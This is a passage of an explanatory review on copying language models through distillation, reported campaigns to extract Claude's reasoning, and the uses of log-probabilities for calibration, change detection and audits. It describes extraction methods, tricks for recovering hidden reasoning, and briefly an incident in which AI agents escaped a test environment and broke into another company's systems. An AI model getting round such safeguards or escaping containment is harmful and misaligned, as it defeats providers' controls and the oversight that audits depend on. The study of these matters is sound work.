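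Neither group of researchers thought the last layer was of much immediate use to a competitor. Carlini and colleagues found no direct practical consequences, though they thought knowing the layer might help other attacks. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing a model's width would not help a rival improve its own model. They also argued that the benefit to customers of being able to check what they were being served outweighed the harm to providers.

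## Copying a language model from its text or its probabilities

A competitor can copy a language model's abilities without its parameters by training another model to imitate its outputs. Researchers call this distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the copy as the student. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with someone else's model through an API, using either the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

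### Two losses

Let c be the context at some position in a text, meaning the prompt and every token so far. The original gives each possible next token v a probability p(v | c), and the copy gives it q(v | c). A copier who has only text treats the token y that the original chose at each position as the correct answer:

L_text = −Σ log q(y | c)

The sum runs over all positions. This is ordinary language-model training on text that the original wrote. *SODA* (2026) calls it sequence-level distillation and describes it as the dominant way to copy closed models. A copier who also has the probabilities can match all of them at every position:

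L_dist = −Σ Σᵥ p(v | c) log q(v | c)

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary. Papers usually write this distribution-level loss as a KL divergence, which measures how far q is from p and differs from the loss only by a term that the copy can't change. Both losses have the same form as those for classifier copies, but the label is now a random draw. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with text alone, the target is the token that the original sampled.

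Suppose only five tokens can follow "The cat slept on the", and the original happens to choose "bed". As with classifiers, a training step moves each of the copy's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the copy's own:

| Next token | Original | Copy | Step from all probabilities | Step from the sample "bed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| bed | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
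| mat | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| roof | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| moon | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The sample lowers "sofa", which is already too low, and raises "bed" 16 times as much as it should. But if the original model chose many times, the steps would average out to those in the fourth column. Sampled text therefore contains the right signal, but with a lot of noise. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) accordingly treats training on sampled text as an unbiased estimate of distribution-level distillation.

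Getting rid of the noise at a single position takes many samples, especially for unlikely tokens:

| Samples | Standard error for "sofa" | Standard error for "moon" | Chance that "moon" never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0044 | Almost zero |

Estimating the probability of "sofa" to within a tenth of its true value takes about 100 samples, while "moon" takes about 4,900. Someone copying the model rarely needs this much accuracy at any one position, because the copy uses the same parameters at every position and errors at thousands of similar positions partly cancel during training.

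A copier who cares more about good answers than about matching the original model may not want its full probability distribution. *SAKI* (2026) compared two training targets at positions where a student's own text needed correcting. The teacher's most likely token gave an average score of 29.0 over eight attempts per problem, slightly better than the 28.4 from a randomly sampled token.

### What goes wrong with the top few probabilities

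If an API returned only the top two log-probabilities in the example, the copier would know that "sofa" has probability 0.50, "bed" has 0.25, and the other three tokens share the remaining 0.25.

Setting the missing probabilities to zero, the obvious approach, makes the copy overconfident, because the loss is then lowest when the copy gives "sofa" 0.67, "bed" 0.33 and everything else 0. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens whether or not the copier rescales the top probabilities to add up to 1.

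Another approach rescales the top probabilities of both models and compares only those. The copy then only has to make "sofa" twice as likely as "bed". It gets a perfect score even if it gives them 0.10 and 0.05 and puts the other 0.85 on "mat", "roof" and "moon". Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, show that at any given position this loss has no gradient in the directions that change only the total probability outside the top k.

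They also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the tokens outside the top 256 had 2.2% of the probability on average. A one-billion-parameter copy trained only on the rescaled top 256 probabilities gave these tokens 7.8%, while one trained on all the probabilities gave them 4.7%. Adding the ordinary text loss lowered the 7.8% to 5.4%, because the text contains some tokens outside the top 256, and training on them corrects some of the misplaced probability.

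A copier can do better by treating all the missing tokens as one extra token with a probability of 0.25. This gives the copy the correct total, but it still has to learn from text how to divide that total among "mat", "roof" and "moon". Even someone who had recovered the original's output layer could not calculate the missing probabilities from a typical top-k list. The published recipes that Khanbayov and Kurban reviewed kept between 10 and 128 tokens, and the calculation would need 14 to about 500 times as many.

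### Scores at equal amounts of text

Anshumann and colleagues ran the closest thing to a full comparison of output levels. They trained copies with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed only what the copy received from a 3-billion-parameter original. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the copy gives to the next token:

| What the copy saw at each position | Loss |
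|---|---|
| The web text alone | 2.81 |
| Top 5, zeros elsewhere | 2.96 |
| Top 5, remainder added to the actual next token | 2.78 |
| Top 50, zeros elsewhere | 2.80 |
| Top 50, one extra entry for the remainder | 2.77 |
| Top 300, zeros elsewhere | 2.76 |
| About 2.4 different tokens sampled from the original | 2.77 |
| About 12 different tokens sampled from the original | 2.75 |
| All probabilities | 2.75 |

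Copying a model from its top five probabilities without correction worked worse than copying it from text alone. With a simple correction, the same five probabilities closed about half of the gap between using text alone and using the full distribution. Sampled tokens worked even better for the same number of values, because they sometimes include unlikely tokens and get the proportions right on average.

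The sampled rows matter for APIs that return only text, since a copier could build the same targets by asking for the next token many times in each context. This would be expensive, because collecting 12 different tokens at each of 10 billion positions would take more than 120 billion draws. Using more text instead may be cheaper. When the researchers trained the small copy on 100 billion tokens, the loss was 2.48 whether it learned from text alone, sampled tokens or all probabilities, although the average benchmark score was still 1.2 points lower with text alone.

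They repeated the experiment with a copy of 3 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter original and 100 billion tokens:

| What the copy saw | Loss | Average benchmark score | Score after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web text alone | 2.37 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| All probabilities | 2.34 | 57.5 | 58.4 |

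The top-12 copy predicted text worse than the copy trained on text alone but scored higher on the benchmarks. The bias seems to damage a copy's probabilities more than its answers, so a copier who only wants right answers could still gain from a short list. However, the top-12 copy did worst of the five on open-ended instructions, where another model graded the responses.

Neither experiment quite matches extraction. The text-only copies learned from web pages, whereas a copier working through an API would train on the original's own text, in which every token is a sample from p. The gap between text and probabilities should therefore be smaller in extraction than in the tables. Probabilities also helped less when Anshumann and colleagues had not first trained the original on the same web text. The probabilities lowered the copy's loss from 2.99 to 2.98 without that training and to 2.96 with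 it. An outsider can't train a commercial model this way.

Other comparisons measure the effect of truncating the probabilities but leave out the text-only case. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that keeping 128 of 32,768 probabilities raised the loss by 0.11, which is more than the total benefit of distillation in either of the tables above. Khanbayov and Kurban found that keeping the top 256 raised the loss by about 0.04 with the Llama pair. But with two pairs of Qwen models, copies trained on the top 1,024 probabilities did better than copies trained on all of them, and they could not explain why.

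The size of the copy mattered more than the length of the list. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was distilled into a 0.6-billion-parameter copy, lengthening the list from the top 64 tokens to the top 1,024 reduced the divergence from 0.825 to 0.731. A 1.7-billion-parameter copy had a divergence of 0.430 with only the top 64.

Truncation can do far more harm if the copy trains on text it wrote itself, with the original supplying probabilities for each position. Where the original was fairly sure of the next token, the divergence was 0.45 with the top 100 probabilities and 0.42 with all of them. Where it was unsure, the divergence was 4.03 with the top 100 and 0.59 with all of them. These copies had no text loss to constrain the probability outside the top 100.

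This kind of training is useful to copiers because it corrects mistakes the copy makes. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning finance. Training on the teacher's text raised the finance score from 34.2 to 58.7 but lowered the general score from 57.8 to 52.1. Teacher feedback on the student's own text gave 59.5 for finance and 55.2 for general. Feedback on the teacher's text gave only 57.6 for finance, so the choice of text seems to have mattered more than the extra detail in the feedback.

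### When the two models split text differently

Distribution-level distillation also assumes that both models use the same tokens. Suppose the copy has a token for "sofa", but the original splits the word into "so" and "fa". The original then returns a probability for "so", which also covers every other word whose first token is "so". To find the probability of "sofa", the copier has to add "so" to the context, send another query for the probability of "fa", and multiply the two numbers. Doing this for a whole vocabulary takes a great many queries per position.

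A copier who trains a model from scratch can use the original's tokenizer if it is public, but one who starts from an existing model usually can't change its tokens easily. Copying from text doesn't require a shared tokenizer, because the copy's own tokenizer can split the text again. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), the strongest closed models usually provide neither full probabilities nor a shared tokenizer, so copiers have only text to train on. The paper also describes a drawback of text, which is that a small model has to learn the original's phrasing as well as its decisions.

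### What the reported campaigns collected

The largest known attempts to copy commercial models have worked with text. Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 of 16 million exchanges concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported, the company told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much higher figures:

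| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Most of these companies wanted Claude's reasoning, the long text that a model writes before its answer. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between tags, and used the transcripts as training text. Claude's API normally returns a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning, so that a program can continue a conversation without seeing the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the reasoning text in new sessions. One company that Anthropic doesn't name tried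 more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

Some exchanges had purposes other than supplying an answer to imitate. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and keeping the replies for training.

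Other American developers have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs, and that Google had documented attempts to copy Gemini. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six include StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime.

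China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). A spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

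Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate. It objects to fake accounts, stolen payment details and copying without permission, which the ministry doesn't address in its defence of the technique. But the counts and most of the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector.

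None of the methods that Anthropic describes needed log-probabilities. Those aimed at Claude couldn't have used them, since *SODA* lists Claude among the models that give outsiders only generated text. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that companies consider text alone worth great trouble and expense. They don't show how much log-probabilities would have added, or whether the copiers would have used them if available.

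### Full reasoning, summaries and answers

If a model reasons before it answers, its provider can also choose whether to return the full reasoning, a summary of it, or only the final answer. The usual list of output types, from labels to logits, doesn't cover this choice. All three options are text, and a copier can train on any of them with the same loss function.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared the three using DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning is visible. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on its outputs and tested them on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on a harder mix of physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench). The figures are percentages:

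| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Full reasoning and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Qwen scored 22 points higher on JEEBench when trained on full reasoning than when trained on answers, and Llama scored about 16 points higher on MATH500. Training on summaries instead of answers added only one or two points. For Qwen, training on answers was worse than no training, probably because the model was already well prepared for this kind of test and the short answers taught it to reason less. The differences between full reasoning and answers are much larger than those between text and probabilities in the experiments of Anshumann and colleagues. The tests are too different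 for an exact comparison, but a provider worried about copying has more reason to hide reasoning than log-probabilities.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found an even larger gap. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on full reasoning, but 6.1% after training on answers. The two papers probably use "answer" differently. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the "final answer" is a short worked solution with the equations in it, so training on such answers still includes some of the steps.

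The trace-rewriting paper also tested a compromise in which the provider rewrites the model's reasoning to make it less useful for training, then shows the rewritten version. The same copy then reached 13.6%. Readers would still see some reasoning, but a copier would gain little more from it than from the answers alone.

Anthropic says that Claude now summarises its reasoning because summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training. It has also stopped new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, a common way to get the model to reveal it. Zhang and colleagues add that showing the original reasoning can expose confidential instructions, safety policies or private information from the conversation.

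Hiding the reasoning leaves a copier with the option of making up a replacement. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to do this in three steps:

1. They collected full reasoning from an open model on 10,000 questions and had another model summarise it in the style of the target's summaries.
2. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write out the reasoning, given the question, the summary and the answer.
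3. They gave this model the target's summaries and answers to 10,000 other questions, and trained the copy on the reasoning that it wrote.

The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns summaries of its reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Its API also reports how many reasoning tokens the customer is billed for, so the researchers could tell that the summaries were typically about a quarter as long as the original. Collecting the 10,000 outputs cost $173.

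Qwen scored only 19.8% on MATH500 and 1.6% on JEEBench when trained directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers. It may have learned from the summaries to announce steps without carrying them out. Training on reconstructed reasoning gave 76.0% and 43.7% when the open model in the first step was DeepSeek-R1. But training on R1's own reasoning, without GPT-5.4 mini, gave 72.2% and 43.7%, and for Llama it worked better than the reconstructions. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so there was little to gain from copying GPT-5.4 mini.

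The test with a much weaker open model is more convincing. Training Qwen on that model's own reasoning gave scores of 63.2% and 19.7%. When the researchers used the weak model only to learn how to expand summaries, then applied this to GPT-5.4 mini's outputs, Qwen reached 73.2% and 31.6%. The extra 10 to 12 points must have come from GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, although Qwen finished only two points above its starting score on MATH500. With this method, Llama's score on a coding test fell from 13.1% to 10.2%.

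The researchers also tried the attack without summaries, using R1 as the open model. Qwen reached 71.8% on MATH500 and 41.6% on JEEBench from GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone, which was 4.2 and 2.1 points lower than with the summaries.

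## What users and researchers gain from log-probabilities

Withholding log-probabilities makes a model harder to copy, but it also affects people who aren't trying to copy it. Customers use log-probabilities to decide which answers to trust. Researchers use them to score tests, to estimate how often a model does something rare, and to check that a provider still serves the same model. Much of this can be done with text alone, though it takes more work.

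### The price of sampling instead

Someone without log-probabilities can estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the true probability of an answer is p, its share after n calls has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error r, and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1 − p) / (p r²)

For an answer with a probability of 1%, a relative error of 10% means an estimate between 0.9% and 1.1%. Sampling gets that close about two times in three after 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 calls. A single log-probability could provide the answer's probability instead.

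| True probability | Calls for a 10% error | Calls for a 50% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4 |
| 10% | 900 | 36 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 396 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 3,996 |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 39,996 |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1's price as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, one call with a 100-token prompt and a one-token answer costs 0.03 cents, and 9,900 such calls cost about $3.09. A test with 1,000 prompts would therefore cost about 31 cents with one call per prompt, or about $3,100 with 9,900 calls per prompt.

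Coarse questions, such as which answer is most likely, need far fewer calls than precise estimates of probability. If "yes" has a probability of 90%, the majority of five sampled answers will be "yes" 99% of the time.

### Deciding which answers to trust

A company that sorts customer reviews with a language model may want to accept high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person. To do this, it needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold for accepting it. Without log-probabilities, the cheapest way to get a score is to have the model write one in words, such as "95% sure".

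The confidence scores that a model states tend to bunch together. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-32B labeled sentences as positive or negative and stated its confidence. The model used only eight different scores, and more than half the time it gave exactly 95%. This leaves few possible thresholds for rejecting low-confidence answers. One threshold rejected 23.6% of answers and left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

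The researchers smoothed these scores with the log-probabilities of the digits. Suppose the model writes "95". The first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The weighted score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 91. With these weighted scores, the researchers needed to reject 28.1% of answers to reach 98% accuracy.

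Log-probabilities did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over four data sets, AUROC was 0.623 for the plain probability of the label, 0.661 for the stated confidence and 0.670 for the digit-weighted score. Averaging four sampled statements of confidence gave 0.678 but cost four times as much as the digit-weighted score. The main benefits of log-probabilities here were finer thresholds and lower cost.

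A test on medical questions showed a much larger advantage. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, put 2,522 US medical licensing questions to nine models from 2024 or earlier. The models usually stated a confidence above 80 whether they were right or wrong. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for the answer token's probability.

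For GPT-4o, the best of the nine models, answers above the most useful probability threshold were right 98% of the time and those below it 66% of the time. When the threshold was based on the model's stated confidence instead, the figures were 95% and 79%. The probability threshold was so high that it rounds to 100%, so an API that rounded probabilities to whole percentages would have hidden much of the useful difference.

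Users of newer models may need log-probabilities less. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade other models' text, for example on how coherent a summary is. The established method, G-Eval, asks for a rating and uses the log-probabilities to average over the possible ratings. Hsiao instead tells the model that it has been overconfident, has it argue for both answers, and then asks for a decision and a confidence. In the GPT-5 generation, this stated confidence worked better than G-Eval on the more subjective criteria.

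Although the comparison covers only three criteria and four GPT models, and changes the prompt as well as the kind of score, it suggests that advice from 2024 to prefer log-probabilities may be out of date. Earlier studies also disagreed, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the kind of score that performs better can depend on how researchers measure the scores, even when the answers are the same.

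*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with a check on whether several sampled answers mean the same thing. The two signals catch different mistakes, but even together they often miss a false answer that the model repeats confidently.

### Multiple-choice tests and perplexity

In a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" instead of sampling an answer. The probability of the correct letter, averaged across the questions, is the model's expected score if its answers were sampled.

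Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated 100 runs of the general-knowledge test MMLU for Llama-3-70B and a version with weights rounded to 8 bits, using each model's probabilities for the answer options. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running it 100 times by sampling would take 1.4 million calls per model. The original model averaged 78.17% and the 8-bit version 77.84%. Single-run scores for either model had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, so one run of each would put them in the wrong order about 5% of the time, and averaging 100 runs removes that doubt.

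This works only if every option appears in the API's list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" on two GPT models and dropped five results because one of the two words was missing from the list. A model may also write the same answer as different tokens, for example with or without a leading space, so a careful user adds the tokens' probabilities.

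Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In the distillation experiments of Anshumann and colleagues, the small copy's loss converts to a perplexity of 16.6 when it is trained on web text alone and 15.6 when it is trained with all probabilities.

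Estimating the probability of a specific text by counting how often the model writes it is impractical. If a model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of one half, it writes that exact sentence about once in a million tries. A researcher studying a text that someone else wrote therefore needs the model's log-probabilities for it, but some closed APIs return them only for text that the model generates. The researcher can instead send the text one token longer each time and look for the next token in the top-k list. This takes 20 calls for 20 tokens and fails wherever the actual next token is not on the list.

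### Estimating rare behaviour

A failure that happens once in 10,000 replies is easy to miss in testing but certain to turn up in a service with millions of users. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

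To avoid so much sampling, the researchers used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sampled replies from that version, and corrected for the change by weighting each harmful reply by

weight = (probability under the original) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/200. Averaging these values over all samples, with harmless replies counted as zero, gives the original's rate of harmful replies. With 500 samples, importance sampling could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful replies 95% of the time. Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

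Computing the weights requires the original model's log-probability for every token of a reply that another model wrote. Top-k lists are usually not enough, because an unlikely reply tends to contain unlikely tokens, which the lists may leave out.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how bad the worst prompt among very many would be for Claude models. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and calculated the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. Each calculation took a single pass through the model. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

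The log-probability of one sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help in general, because a model can give the same instructions in countless ways. To measure useful instructions in any wording, Jones and colleagues had to go back to sampling, with 100 to 500 replies for each of 10,000 prompts, at least a million in total. Even computing one sentence's log-probability required inside access, since customers get only text from Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

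### Noticing that a model has changed

A customer who tests a model in March has no guarantee of getting the same model in June. The provider may have retrained it, rounded its weights to save money, or changed a hidden prompt. Log-probabilities have had their clearest advantage in detecting these changes.

Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for one output token with the top log-probabilities. It repeats this ten times, averages each token's log-probability, and compares the averages with those from an earlier date. To judge whether a difference is real, it shuffles the old and new answers together many times and checks how often a random split produces a difference as large.

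The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. AUROC here is the chance that a comparison involving an altered model gives a bigger difference than one between two samples of the same model:

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Repeated algebra test | Multiple-choice answers | 0.878 | $332 |
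| Comparison of sampled replies | 50-token texts | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record to check these against. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied to their questions but would not give details.

A better text-only method soon closed most of the gap. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. At the minimum temperature, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Label-only extraction uses the decision boundary in the same way.

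It reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Working without log-probabilities had cost about 2,400 times as much as tracking them, and now cost about 16 times as much, although the two papers used somewhat different sets of models. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. On two others, the method failed because the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

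Checking that a provider serves the advertised model in the first place is harder, because the auditor has no earlier answers to compare. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by open models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. They judged log-probabilities the strongest software check. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and differences in hardware and software change the log-probabilities even when the model is genuine.

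An auditor who has a copy of the model may not need log-probabilities from the provider. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) collects ordinary replies and scores them on a local copy of the model, looking for replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. A few hundred requests were enough to catch a provider that swapped in another model 10% of the time. The method also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 plain honest endpoints tested. It can't check a closed model, because outsiders have no copy to score with.

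### How much detail each use needs

| Use | What the API must return |
|---|---|
| Flagging likely errors in a short answer | The chosen token's value |
| Perplexity of a text | One value per token, for text the user supplies |
| Probability of a specific rare reply | One value per token, for text the user supplies |
| Importance sampling | One value per token, for text the user supplies |
| Thresholds that compare several labels | The top few, if they include every label |
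| Digit-weighted confidence | The top few, up to ten digits |
| Multiple-choice scores | The top few, if they include every option |
| Detecting a change in the model | The top few (5 to 20 on the endpoints tested in 2025) |
| Checking which model's output space an answer lies in | The full vector, or enough biased queries to rebuild it |

Only the last use needs the full vector of log-probabilities, which someone extracting the final layer also wants. The uses that top-k lists serve poorly need a score for text the user supplies instead, which is one number per position.

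### Where log-probabilities mislead

Users can take a probability at face value only if the model is calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found good calibration in nearly all its tests of base models, which have learned only to predict text, as long as they answered without reasoning first. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can undo this calibration.

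*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an average gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy on mathematical problems for every model it tested, mostly from overconfidence. A model with a gap that large might assign 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, now a common way to train reasoning, made the overconfidence worse. Bentegeac and colleagues found errors above 40% for the smallest of their nine models but below 10% for GPT-4o.

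A model's confidence scores can rank its answers well even when they are poorly calibrated. If its "99%" answers are right 80% of the time and its "95%" answers 60%, a customer with labelled examples can still choose a sensible threshold or correct the scale. But some rankings are weak. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), four ways of turning log-probabilities into confidence ranked the problems identically, and that ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with correctness.

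Long reasoning causes a separate problem. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, it is almost certain to write "C" next, even if the reasoning was unsound. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) avoided it by interrupting the models during their reasoning and asking for an answer. In two of its tests, the interruption came after 95% of the reasoning.

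Another remedy is to use the log-probabilities of the reasoning. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that scores based on the whole text were better calibrated than scores based on the answer alone, though the difference was not always clear. Customers whose provider hides the reasoning can use neither remedy, because they can get log-probabilities only for the final answer, which are the least informative.

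Log-probabilities can also vary between calls with the same prompt. Over two weeks, the values GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" fluctuated around steady averages, so Chauvin and colleagues averaged ten calls instead of relying on one. The returned values may also not match how often the model gives an answer. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) recommends counting sampled answers instead if an API rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1 or picks tokens by a rule that doesn't match those probabilities.

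### The dispute over access

Auditors and academics usually ask for more than log-probabilities. Casper, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send queries and read outputs misses too much. Access to weights and internal activity allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model works, and retraining to bring out hidden abilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats queries and outputs as the minimum for a useful audit, notes that they carry fewer risks than deeper access, and does not settle when an audit needs more.

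In practice the developer decides what access outside researchers get, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give a recent example in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

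Goyal and colleagues also measured how much each level of access helps an auditor, by training small networks to perform three kinds of audit. In the first, they estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates, but deeper access barely helped, because the outputs already contain what this audit measures.

In the second, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Labels alone did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding all the hidden layers raised it by about 0.11 more.

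In the third audit, which looked for lies by four large language models, log-probabilities helped modestly. Most of the improvement came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. But even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the auditing networks had not trained on. For one of those kinds, log-probabilities worked best and adding hidden layers made the results worse. So the case for deeper access is stronger than the case for log-probabilities alone, but deeper access doesn't guarantee a reliable audit.

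Goyal and colleagues say that companies resist to protect trade secrets and private information. They also point out that even API access can help outsiders work out a model's properties, extract training data, distil the model or get past its safeguards. The companies' best evidence for withholding log-probabilities is that researchers have cheaply recovered OpenAI's final layers and reconstructed hidden prompts. Distillation is weaker evidence, because the campaigns Anthropic reported used text rather than log-probabilities.

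Even so, access to log-probabilities has narrowed among the leading models. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI and DeepSeek as returning the top 20 log-probabilities, Google's Vertex AI the top five, and Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock none. By September 2026, Hsiao reported that Google had withdrawn them from Gemini with version 3.1 Pro, which left GPT as the only one of the three big American model families still returning them. Merdjanovska and colleagues, however, list OpenAI among the services that don't return them, so availability probably depends on the model.

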